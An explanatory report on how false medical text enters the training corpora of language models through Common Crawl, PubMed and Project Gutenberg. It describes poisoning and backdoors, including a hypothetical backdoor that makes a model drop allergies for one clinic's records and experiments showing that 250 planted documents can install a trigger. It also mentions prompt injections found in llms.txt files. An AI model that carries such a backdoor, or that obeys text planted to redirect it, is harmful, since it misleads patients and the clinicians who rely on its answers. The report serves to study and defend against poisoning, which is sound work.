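# Data poisoning of medical text in public corpora: Common Crawl, PubMed and Project Gutenberg

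## Background: training on public text, and what data poisoning is

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in a language model's training data to change the model's output or behavior. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Most of their medical knowledge comes from very large collections of public text that nobody reads in full, and false medical claims can enter those collections on purpose or by accident.

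### From text to chatbot

Researchers call such a collection a corpus. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, the units of text that a model reads. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. A short common word is usually one token, while the name of a drug may take several.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. For example, if the text contains the sentence "The usual first drug for type 2 diabetes is metformin," the model receives everything up to "is" and assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of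 numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This calculation doesn't check whether the sentence is true. If the sentence had named a useless herb, the program would have adjusted the model towards predicting the herb. Which of the two the trained model favours depends on the rest of the corpus.

A common rule of thumb is to train a language model on 20 tokens of text per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, therefore needs 260 billion tokens, or about 195 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would take a little under 1,500 years to read them.

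Software therefore selects the text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for web text. A crawler copies pages, and an extraction program removes menus and other text outside the main content. Simple rules then discard documents that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols, and a language detector keeps only English (in the paper's case). Finally, a quality filter scores documents and drops those that don't resemble good text. The filter doesn't check facts, so a fluent page that gives the wrong dose can score as well as one that gives the right dose.

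A snapshot is a copy of a source taken at one date and not updated afterwards. Developers usually train on snapshots, so later corrections at the source don't reach the model. Provenance is the record of where a document came from, when someone copied it and who could have changed it. Without that record, a checker who finds a false passage in a corpus has little information for tracing how it got there.

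A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training on smaller, more carefully chosen data turns it into an assistant. Developers can work on medicine directly at this stage. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes dedicated training for health conversations and tests that the company builds with hundreds of physicians. Post-training does not necessarily remove the effects of false text from pretraining. When Graf and colleagues gave poisoned models a round of post-training on clean data, the planted preference weakened, more so in the larger models, but some of it survived.

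Many chatbots now get medical text from live search as well as from training. When a user asks a question, the system fetches web pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model composes an answer from both, and its parameters do not change. Karandeep Singh, who heads health AI at the University of California San Diego's hospital system, described such tools as "a better entry portal into web search" in the Associated Press article *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). Taking down a web page may fix a false answer that the system drew from it through live search, but it does not change a model that learned the falsehood in training.

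### Three public sources

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that has copied pages from the open web since the late 2000s and gives the copies away. Each new crawl holds billions of pages, including hospital websites, government advice, shops, personal blogs and the comments on them.

PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. It holds references and, for most articles, abstracts. Its companion, PubMed Central, is an archive of full articles, and people often use "PubMed" for either one.

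Project Gutenberg, started in 1971, is a volunteer library of more than 75,000 free electronic books. Most are there because their US copyright has expired, so the medical ones tend to predate antibiotics.

Developers like all three sources because they are free to read and comparatively easy to download in bulk. Common Crawl's main attraction is its size. Graf and colleagues report that it supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other public corpora. PubMed and PubMed Central are tiny by comparison, but they offer dense technical writing that carries the reputation of medical journals. Project Gutenberg supplies long stretches of edited prose with few copyright concerns. A source's reputation is a reason to expect good writing, but how much it also suggests that the statements are true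 varies by source and, within PubMed, by document.

### Poisoning, accidents and backdoors

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, explains that models learn from public text, including personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who can publish online can write something that may end up in training data. Most people who publish false medical claims online believe them or are selling something to human readers. Other false claims come from older texts, such as those written in 1890, and were standard teaching at the time. False or outdated text that enters training data without anyone intending to affect a model is accidental contamination.

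Data poisoning differs from accidental error in intent, which is often invisible in the text itself. A page praising a quack cancer cure reads the same whether its author wanted to reach patients or chatbots, and the training program treats it the same way. Intent still matters to a checker because it affects where errors are likely to be. Accidental errors follow the habits of their source, so a checker can look in likely places such as old books or retracted papers. Someone who plants text chooses the subject and the place, and may run the public filtering tools beforehand to see what passes. Some cases don't fit neatly into either category. AI Central's *Bixonimania* describes one, an eye condition that a Gothenburg researcher invented and posted online to see whether AI systems would pick it up.

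Poisoning takes two forms, which need different tests. One is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a hospital might use a model to summarise patient records, and someone might have planted training documents that teach it to leave out drug allergies whenever a record names one small clinic. The model summarises every other record correctly, so a tester who does not think of that clinic will find nothing wrong.

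Trigger-free poisoning changes a model's answers to ordinary questions, with no code word needed. Suppose someone plants articles and forum posts claiming, in many different wordings, that an invented supplement called Glucarel lets people with type 2 diabetes stop their medication. A model trained on this text may then mention Glucarel to a patient who asks how to manage diabetes. This kind of poisoning is easier to find, since a tester can ask the same question as the patient, but it can reach every user who raises the subject.

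Graf and colleagues tested something close to the second case. They wrote short passages favouring one of two rival companies, such as Pfizer or Moderna, and mixed them into the pretraining data of small models. They then tested whether the models gave a higher probability to new passages favouring the same company than to identical passages with the names swapped. The planted text clearly shifted these probabilities. This mechanism is the one that matters for medicine, though preferring one vaccine maker to another is very different from recommending a dangerous dose.

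### Measuring poison: share and number

Researchers can measure the amount of poison as a poison rate, which is the fraction of training tokens that comes from planted text, or as the number of planted documents, regardless of corpus size. Graf and colleagues used poison rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. A 2025 experiment on medical misinformation, published in *Nature Medicine*, also stated its doses as a fraction of training tokens.

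If the effect of poisoning depends on the share of training text that is poisoned, an attacker needs more text as corpora grow, which protects the largest models. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, a larger corpus gives no protection.

Anthropic, together with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, set up an experiment to tell these apart. The team trained 72 models of four sizes and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in their training data. The documents carried a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few to work reliably at any size. With 250 the backdoor took hold in all four, although the larger models had read far more clean text. Those 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, and simple division gives their share of each corpus at the standard 20 tokens per parameter:

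| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the backdoor worked in every row. For this kind of attack, the number of poisoned documents therefore predicts success better than their share does. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish.

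The figure of 250 may also not apply to false medical beliefs. A model learns what follows an unusual trigger phrase almost entirely from the planted documents, because the phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus. But if the planted documents make a false claim about diabetes, the model also learns from everything else the corpus contains about diabetes, and a bigger corpus generally contains more. The poisoned share of the corpus would therefore probably matter again.

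The results of Graf and colleagues suggest that the poison rate matters more than the absolute amount of poison. They held the rate fixed while increasing model size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and the training text in step. At a rate of 0.001%, the smallest model saw about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest about 520,000, yet the shift in the pretrained models' preferences stayed roughly stable across sizes. If the absolute amount were decisive, the largest model should have shifted most, unless the effect had already levelled off at the smallest amount. That is a real possibility, because the stability was clearest at the higher rates. Whether the rate or the amount matters more for medical claims remains open, so a checker does best to ask for both, along with the size of the corpus.

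Both figures count only text that has already reached the training set, and much of the text planted on the web never will. The chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the final training set is its inclusion probability, which has to be estimated separately.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. In January, its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* had put the weekly figure at over 230 million. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, also from January 2026, gives figures of more than 40 million people a day and over 5% of all messages. These totals include everything from planning an exercise routine to wondering whether to stop a heart drug, and they exclude other chatbots. In a US survey cited in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust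 in AI*, 84% of people who use AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini.

Polls give a better idea of what people want to know. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A June poll from KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

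In the Pew survey, 47% of users called the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% called it unhelpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because people who need to ask often struggle to spot a wrong answer. KFF found that 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health advice. Regular users were more confident, which could reflect experience or misplaced trust.

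A doctor may catch the error later. In an earlier KFF poll (2026), from March, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year later consulted a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about mental health. The rest had the chatbot's answer and whatever else they looked up. The same poll found that 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine. Many search engines now place an AI-written summary among the results, so more people probably read medical text from a language model than say they asked one.

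## Finding out where a corpus gets its medical text

A checker starts by counting the medical terms in each part of a corpus to find where its medical text is, then sorts the parts by who could have changed the text before it was copied in. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which reports the *Nature Medicine* experiment mentioned above, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) did both for a corpus called The Pile. The same method works on any corpus that labels its documents by source.

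### Counting medical terms

The Pile is an open training corpus that the research group EleutherAI built in 2020. The paper *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes its 22 subsets, which range from PubMed Central to emails from the energy company Enron. The largest subset is pages from Common Crawl, with 18.1% of the text. PubMed Central is second with 14.4%, PubMed abstracts make up 3.1%, and Project Gutenberg makes up 2.2%.

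Those shares include repetition. In one pass through The Pile, a model trains on the PubMed subsets twice, Project Gutenberg two and a half times and the Common Crawl pages once, because Gao and colleagues gave extra weight to text they considered better. Without the repetition, Common Crawl's share would be 27.5% and PubMed Central's 10.9%. A checker should ask for the shares after repetition, since they describe what the model was trained on.

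A subset's size is a poor guide to how much medical text it holds, so Alber and colleagues searched every subset of The Pile for 60 medical concepts and their synonyms. According to TechSpot, 20 concepts came from general medicine, 20 from neurosurgery and 20 from medications. Synonyms matter because a page about high blood pressure may never use the word "hypertension". A standard source of them is the US National Institutes of Health's Metathesaurus, which links equivalent terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies. The search found over 14 million mentions, in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents.

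Alber and colleagues found that terms related to depression, stroke and blood pressure were the most frequent, while the names of particular drugs were among the rarest. Some of the common terms have other meanings, so a plain text search for "depression" also counts depressions in the ground. For rare terms, a small number of planted documents can make up a large share of the mentions. If a corpus mentions a drug 2,000 times and someone plants 500 documents that each mention it once, a fifth of all mentions would be planted. The same 500 documents would be a much smaller share of the mentions of depression. Common conditions dominate a total over 60 concepts, so anyone concerned about one drug should count its mentions separately.

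A checker can get a rough count of a phrase in a corpus without downloading it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper about what language models say about themselves, used a public index called infini-gram to count phrases in The Pile, which has 383 billion tokens by the index's count, and in Dolma 1.7, a 2.6-trillion-token forerunner of Dolma 3. The index distinguishes capital from small letters and straight from curly apostrophes, so each count in the paper is the sum of several searches. Counting "Alzheimer's disease" would also take several searches. The paper also warns that Dolma 1.7 is only a stand-in for the training text of OLMo 2, one of the models it examines. Medical counts have the same weakness whenever a model's training mixture differs from the public corpus being searched.

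### Sorting the parts by who could change them

Alber and colleagues next labelled each subset "stable" or "vulnerable". They called a subset vulnerable if it contains information that does not pass through well-structured human moderation, such as peer review, expert verification, government vetting or something similarly rigorous. The Pile no longer changes, so the label describes whether a user could get misinformation into a subset if someone collected it again from the same source today.

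By this rule seven subsets are vulnerable:

- the Common Crawl pages
- OpenWebText2, which holds web pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up
- GitHub, where people mostly share code but can upload any kind of file
- the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange
- the discussion site Hacker News
- film and television subtitles that users submitted to OpenSubtitles
- YouTube subtitles, which don't have to match what the speaker says

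The other 15 are stable. They include both PubMed subsets, Project Gutenberg, US court opinions, patents and the proceedings of the European Parliament.

The vulnerable subsets supply 43.6% of The Pile's text, based on the sum of the weights that Gao and colleagues give. They supply a smaller share of its medical content, largely because PubMed supplies most of the medical mentions in the corpus. AMPLYFI (2025), a market intelligence company, gives their share of the medical concepts as 27.4% in its summary of the study, which would be about 3.8 million of the 14 million mentions. Alber and colleagues still call Common Crawl's contribution significant. Its pages make up about two fifths of the vulnerable text and probably a larger share of the vulnerable medical text, since much of the other vulnerable text is computer code and discussion of programming.

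### What the labels leave out

The labels reflect who moderates a source, not whether its contents are true. Alber and colleagues count Project Gutenberg as stable because nobody can now corrupt a book from before 1919, though they accept that such books may contain outdated medicine. They count PubMed as stable because the National Library of Medicine regulates it. Whether either source deserves the label depends on what its moderators check.

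Some of the other stable subsets have moderators with no particular interest in medicine. Books3 came from a file-sharing site for pirated books, and it counts as stable because membership was usually by invitation and users voted on uploads. BookCorpus2 holds self-published books that passed some check for quality and copyright. So a self-published book recommending a diet against cancer would be in a stable subset, while a hospital's website would be in a vulnerable one because it reaches the corpus through Common Crawl.

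Wikipedia is the hardest source to classify because anyone can edit it, even without an account. Alber and colleagues rate it stable because its volunteers have a reputation for catching bad edits. They add that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed, and that an edit timed to coincide with a crawl or data release could get into the copy. The copy would keep that edit even if a volunteer later undid it. Wikipedia makes up only 1.5% of The Pile, but each pass through the dataset includes it three times, more than any other subset.

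A single label also doesn't distinguish deliberate from accidental error. A checker would learn more by recording, for each source, who can add or edit text, what the moderators check for and the date of the copy. The checker could then see that Project Gutenberg seems safe from tampering but shouldn't be relied on for treatment advice.

### What newer corpora contain

The Pile has an unusually large share of medical literature for a general corpus, so its figures are a poor guide to newer corpora, four of which have public documentation. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Dolma 3 Mix, the 5.9 trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI selected from its Dolma 3 collection for the main stage of training its Olmo 3 models. FineWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025) presents about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright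 or under a permissive licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) draws on 30 sources with similar legal conditions.

| Corpus | Web crawl | Scientific literature | Old books and newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 28.1% (Common Crawl 18.1%, OpenWebText2 10.0%) | PubMed 17.5%, plus other sciences | Project Gutenberg 2.2% |
| Dolma 3 Mix | Common Crawl 76.1%, plus 2.6% mathematical pages from the same crawl | 13.6% academic PDFs from all fields, plus 0.9% from a preprint server | No separate source |
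| FineWeb | 100% | No separate source | No separate source |
| Common Corpus | None so far | 14.1%, all fields | 44.3% |
| Common Pile | Openly licensed pages from Common Crawl | Includes PubMed Central | Includes Project Gutenberg |

The percentages are shares of bytes for The Pile, of tokens for Dolma 3 Mix and Common Corpus, and of documents for FineWeb.

Dolma 3 Mix doesn't list PubMed separately, and its closest source is a collection of academic PDFs. The Allen Institute's crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and gathered 238 million files, of which 108 million remained after filtering. These presumably include biomedical articles, but they also include whatever else such sites host as PDFs, so a checker can't apply PubMed's label to this collection.

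The Pile's entire PubMed text, including repeats, comes to roughly 67 billion tokens, which would be only about 1.1% of Dolma 3 Mix. Ordinary web pages probably supply a much larger share of Dolma 3 Mix's medical content than the 27.4% that The Pile gets from all its vulnerable subsets, but finding the actual share would require a new count.

Common Crawl's share of Dolma 3 also depends on the measure. The 97% that Graf and colleagues give is its share of the documents available for selection. Web pages are shorter than academic papers, so they make up 87% of the available tokens. The share fell to 76% after the developers chose how much to take from each source. They made that choice by training many small models on different mixtures and using the test results to predict the best one. They also sorted the web pages into 24 topics, each with 20 levels of quality. A checker could use topic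 labels like these to start with the pages most likely to discuss health.

Before post-training, an Olmo 3 model is trained on the main mix and then on another 100 billion tokens in a stage called midtraining. The developers prefer to save small but valuable sources for midtraining. A medical collection of 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.2% of the main mix but 10% of the midtraining mix, so anyone tracing the model's medical text needs the composition of both.

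Common Corpus, by contrast, contains no general web crawl yet, although Langlais and colleagues plan to add openly licensed web archives. Its largest section consists of books and periodicals, including 199 billion tokens of US newspapers published between 1690 and 1963. An attacker would have little opportunity to plant a false claim in that section, but it could still contain false medical claims by accident, since old newspapers often carried advertisements for patent medicines. Langlais and colleagues use a classifier to filter the old texts for violence and for bias about race, gender, religion and disability, but not for obsolete treatments.

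Scanned pages are a further source of error because the software that reads them makes mistakes. Langlais and colleagues use a language model to correct these mistakes. They report that the model is generally faithful to the original but may rewrite badly damaged passages instead of restoring them. A change that might be harmless in a novel could do harm in a table of doses, even if it altered only one digit.

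The Common Pile includes openly licensed articles from PubMed Central, selected books from Project Gutenberg, and pages with a suitable Creative Commons marker from 52 snapshots of Common Crawl. Kandpal and colleagues manually checked the 1,000 websites with the most text and kept only those whose entire content had a Creative Commons licence. Few web corpora get this much manual review, but the reviewers were checking copyright, so a site giving dangerous advice under an open licence would have passed.

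### Medical models and closed developers

Models built for medicine appear to avoid the problem, because their documentation lists medical sources. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* gives four examples: Meditron trained on 48 billion tokens of medical papers, abstracts and guidelines; PMC-LLaMA on books and papers; BioMistral on medical papers; and MMed-LLM-2 on 25 billion tokens from multilingual datasets and textbooks.

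All four started from general models that other organisations had already trained. Meditron, for instance, is a further-trained version of Meta's LLaMA 2, which was itself trained on two trillion tokens. The 48 billion medical tokens are therefore a little over 2% of Meditron's total training data. They came last and were all about medicine, so they probably have a disproportionate influence on its medical answers. Still, a supplier who describes such a model as trained on medical literature has left out most of its training data, so a checker has to trace the general model's corpus as well.

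A medical corpus can also come from the internet rather than journals. *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet* (2025) gives the relatively small size of public medical text collections as the reason for this approach. Some older models used both kinds of source. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* lists the training data of BioMegatron, a small model that predates current chatbots, as PubMed abstracts, PubMed Central articles, Wikipedia, news and OpenWebText.

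The same list describes ChatGPT's sources only as publicly available web pages, books and code repositories. The specific sources are undisclosed. The web pages could come from Common Crawl or the developer's own crawl, and the books could be collections of Victorian home remedies or current textbooks. An outsider can't count medical terms in text that the developer hasn't identified, or work out who could have changed it.

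A report that a company has used a corpus doesn't necessarily show that its models were trained on it. Langlais and colleagues name Anthropic among the users of Common Corpus, but the use they cite was in experiments on how models work internally, which is no evidence that Claude learned medicine from the old newspapers in that corpus. Outsiders can search an open corpus instead, but the counts they get may differ greatly from those in a closed model's training data.

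## Checking Common Crawl: who reviews its pages

Common Crawl supplies most of the text in several of the corpora described above, but nobody checks its pages for medical accuracy before they enter the archive. The organisation leaves cleaning to the developers who use its data, and they mostly rely on automatic filters that don't measure medical accuracy.

### How pages get into the archive

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google. He worried that Google's store of web data would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and he wanted small companies and researchers to have similar data for free. According to Common Crawl, the archive now holds more than 10 pebibytes (about 11 million gigabytes) and adds about one crawl a month. The organisation has about 18 staff.

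*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical crawl. Between August 7 and August 20, the crawler copied 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, or almost 1,800 pages a second. About a third of the pages were at addresses that Common Crawl had not visited before. The October crawl was about the same size, at 2.16 billion pages by Common Crawl's count. For each page, the archive stores the website's raw response, metadata such as links, and a plain-text version. It rarely includes images or PDFs.

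Common Crawl (2025) put the number of pages its crawler could visit at more than a trillion, so a crawl of this size covers only about 0.2% of them.

The crawler chooses what to crawl mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to all other sites in the network of links. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula for a site v as H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), where the sum runs over every other site u and d(v,u) is the number of links in the shortest path from u to v. If 100 sites link directly to a hospital's website and another 10,000 reach it in two links, they add 100 × 1 + 10,000 × ½ = 5,100 to its score. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to inflate with artificial links than PageRank, the better-known alternative.

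In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) describes the next steps, based on 2023 interviews with Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer. The crawler applies a domain's score to all of its pages, then raises the priority of pages that are new or that it hasn't visited for a while. It also copies more pages from high-scoring domains. None of these steps measures accuracy. A link from a doctor debunking a clinic's cancer cure raises the clinic's score as much as a link from a satisfied customer does, and a comment on a popular forum benefits from the forum's score, whoever wrote it.

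The crawler also estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely change (Common Crawl, 2026). This leaves more capacity for new pages. But if a site's owner corrects a dose on a page that hasn't changed for years, the crawler may not copy the correction for a long time.

### Why Common Crawl doesn't curate

Common Crawl leaves harmful and false pages in on purpose. The director told Baack that someone measuring how common hate speech is in a country needs the archive to include it, and that "it's sort of up to the downstream user to do content classification". The same reasoning applies to medicine, since a researcher studying vaccine rumours needs copies of them. This policy is sensible for an archive, but a developer who trains a chatbot on the archive gets the rumours too.

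The only manual review Baack found was for spam. Some networks of junk pages link mostly to each other and can trap the crawler, so staff watch for them and intervene by hand. They do this to keep the crawl varied, so a fluent page promoting a useless remedy on an ordinary website would give them no reason to intervene.

Recent statements suggest that the policy hasn't changed. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) describes the mission as preserving the public web and providing open access to it. Skrenta, the executive director, wants the data to represent the web's languages, communities and cultures, and the data-quality work described in the update concerns languages. In 2025 Common Crawl did add labels from IBM's GneissWeb project, which rate pages for quality and sort them into categories, including medical. These labels help a checker find medical pages, but they don't show which ones are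 correct.

Reading everything would be impossible anyway. One trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. At 250 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 25,000 years to read them. Common Crawl's 18 staff would need about 1,400 years, not counting time to look anything up. The ordinary Common Crawl pages in Dolma 3 Mix total about 4.5 trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 110,000 years.

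Reading only the medical pages would be a smaller job, though no developer is known to have tried it. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a paper about building training data for medical models, ran an automatic topic classifier over three large web collections, FineWeb-2, FinePDFs and FineWiki. Less than 10% of each was medical. At 10%, the medical text in a trillion tokens of web text would take one person 2,500 working years to read. A thousand clinicians could read it in two and a half years, but checking its claims would take them far longer.

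### Developers reuse each other's filtered versions

Few developers start from the raw archive. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Many of those versions came from other developers. For example, Google made C4 from a single crawl in 2019, and EleutherAI made Pile-CC, the Common Crawl part of The Pile.

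Filtering Common Crawl is expensive, and developers can compare models more easily if they train on the same filtered version. BigScience, an international research project, included one in its own corpus partly for that reason, according to Baack. But the people who made the popular versions wanted to train a model, not maintain a dataset, so they generally didn't update their filters after publication. A false page that got through in 2019 can therefore end up in the training data of models built years later by developers who never looked at the original crawl.

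Medical developers also rely on standard web filtering. *Where Does the Signal Live?* uses three collections that had already been through it, and accepts it as the quality baseline. The paper then scores the medical pages for properties including educational quality and the density of medical terms. A confident article about a quack treatment could score well on both.

### What each filter looks for

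The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full account of its filtering. *Olmo 3* describes starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls and ending with a pool of 8 trillion tokens. To see what such a pipeline does with a medical error, imagine two versions of a well-written, 1,000-word article about a common drug, identical except that one has an extra zero in the maximum daily dose.

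**Text extraction.** The software that strips out menus and other clutter can work from a page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compared three extraction tools with the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. The tools led to average benchmark scores of 44.0% to 44.7%, against 40.6% for Common Crawl's text, which helps explain why most large pipelines start from the HTML. Extraction would leave both versions of the drug article intact, but it might remove a label in the margin marking the page as an advertisement, or a banner announcing a correction.

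Besides the rules on length, repetition and symbols, some pipelines drop pages that contain words from a blocklist. C4 used a list aimed mainly at pornography, and Baack notes that it also removed harmless pages from LGBTQIA+ communities. Such a list could easily remove sound advice on sexual health. An article that recommends a dangerous dose would pass all of these rules.

**Language.** Both versions are in good English, so the language detector keeps them.

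The Allen Institute's software first looks for exact copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each document. Identical documents always have the same hash. The software then looks for near copies with MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. The usual measure of overlap is the number of word sequences that both documents contain, divided by the number that appear in either.

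Suppose the software compares sequences of five words. Each version of the article has 996 of them, and the altered dose changes five. The two versions therefore share 991 of 1,001 distinct sequences, an overlap of 99%. For its academic PDFs, the Allen Institute looked for pairs with an overlap of at least 75%, so the two versions would count as duplicates by that standard. The pipeline would keep only one, and it doesn't use medical accuracy to choose which.

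Removing duplicates still gives some protection against false text, because it leaves only one copy of a hoax that hundreds of sites have copied word for word. It does much less against a popular myth that thousands of people have written about in their own words.

**Quality filter.** The last program learns from examples of text the developers want and text they don't. For Olmo 3, the good examples came from four collections of questions and answers. OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat consist largely of AI-written text, WildChat holds real conversations with ChatGPT, and ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The bad examples were a sample of ordinary web pages. The filter therefore favours pages that resemble a helpful answer. A clear, friendly article with the wrong dose may well score higher than a correct but dense package leaflet, and an extra zero in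 a dose would hardly change the score of a 1,000-word page.

In the Olmo 3 pipeline, a high score can also multiply an error, because the developers repeated the highest-scoring pages in each topic. In their example, the pipeline discards the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times, the maximum they allow. If the article with the extra zero were in the top 5%, the model would train on the wrong dose seven times.

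An article that gets through one pipeline will probably get through others. *FLUX* (2026), which proposes a new pipeline, describes the core design of existing ones as "largely homogeneous", with most relying on general rules for repetition, language and rough quality. Researchers have also proposed filters aimed at harmful content. A fluent planted text may still be discarded, since filters remove most web text of every kind. Researchers have measured survival directly for planted comments.

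### How much health misinformation remains

The most direct evidence comes from *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), which estimated how many documents in the public corpora C4, RedPajama and Dolma (an earlier relative of Dolma 3) support 12 disputed medical claims. The table gives these estimates for six of the claims, with the supporting documents' share of the relevant documents in brackets.

| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
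|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 46,000 (31%) | 700 (44%) | 19,000 (25%) |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 27,000 (30%) | No figure | 7,700 (35%) |
| Gerson therapy, a diet-based regimen, treats cancer | 7,200 (52%) | 150 (50%) | 1,800 (57%) |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 5,000 (61%) | 130 (75%) | 3,300 (56%) |
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 330 (66%) | 45 (95%) | 83 (54%) |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 330 (4%) | 1 (4%) | 390 (10%) |

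C4 has no figure for ivermectin because its text dates from before the pandemic.

The claimed link between vaccines and autism is the best known and has the most supporting documents, but not the highest share of support. The figures for Dolma imply roughly 150,000 documents on the subject, most of which don't support a link, presumably because journalists, doctors and health agencies have spent years rebutting it. Fewer people have rebutted magnet therapy, so a model trained on Dolma is trained on about twice as many documents that support it as don't.

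As with rarely mentioned drugs, planted text would matter most for less discussed claims. Another 250 documents would increase the number supporting a link between vaccines and autism by about 0.5%. They would increase the number supporting magnet therapy by 75%, and for a newly invented drug they would be the only documents.

These counts probably understate the problem. They cover a dozen famous claims and omit wrong doses, missed drug interactions and outdated advice. They also don't isolate Common Crawl, because Dolma and RedPajama include other sources. Only C4 consists entirely of crawled pages, and it is old and comparatively small.

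Filtering can also increase the share of health pages. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) found that health pages made up more of C4 and FineWeb, two filtered versions of Common Crawl, than of the raw pages. This is partly because quality filters remove many shopping sites. Content about extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts accounted for 91% of what the paper labelled toxic in its category of self-inflicted harm. The paper doesn't give a separate figure for false medical claims because it counts misinformation and bias together as ideological harm.

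### What outsiders can check

Both studies were possible because anyone can download the data, which is the best argument for Common Crawl. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, and Baack found that leading companies increasingly keep their training data secret for competitive reasons. A private crawl might be cleaner than Common Crawl, because its owner can filter it as strictly as it likes. But outsiders can't check, so a hospital that wants to know whether a private crawl included a particular page has to rely on what the company says.

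The hospital can check Common Crawl itself. The public index lists each page's address, when it was copied and its exact position in the archive's files. Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, has a copy of the index for the April 2026 crawl, and anyone can search its 2.19 billion rows on rented computers. The hospital can then open the stored page and read what the crawler copied. This provides much of the page's provenance, but doesn't show who could have edited it before it was copied.

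Outsiders can search the text itself because the data is public, but this takes more work, and someone has to fund it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes a project to index FineWeb so that people can search it for problematic content. The paper also mentions a 2021 audit that covered only 1% of one set of Common Crawl files, about 81 gigabytes, because the researchers lacked the hardware for more.

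An open archive is also easier to target, since anyone can see which sites it includes. Common Crawl encourages businesses to make sure their content is in AI training data, and in 2026 it released a free guide to help marketers stay visible to its crawler. Hospitals and companies selling useless supplements both have good reason to follow that advice. Some text in the archive is already there to influence AI systems. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 copies of llms.txt, a file that websites publish for language models to read, and found that a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take over a model's behaviour.

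### Getting a page out again

A dispute over news articles shows that Common Crawl has little control over pages it has already published. On November 4, 2025, *The Atlantic* accused the organisation of apparently lying to publishers about its activities. Common Crawl had agreed to remove articles from *The New York Times* and from publishers represented by the Danish Rights Alliance, but the magazine found that articles from both were still available (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

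Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), published the same day, denies any lying. It explains that the archive's file format prevents anyone from editing the files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for a removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A search that returns "no captures" therefore doesn't prove that a page is absent from the stored files.

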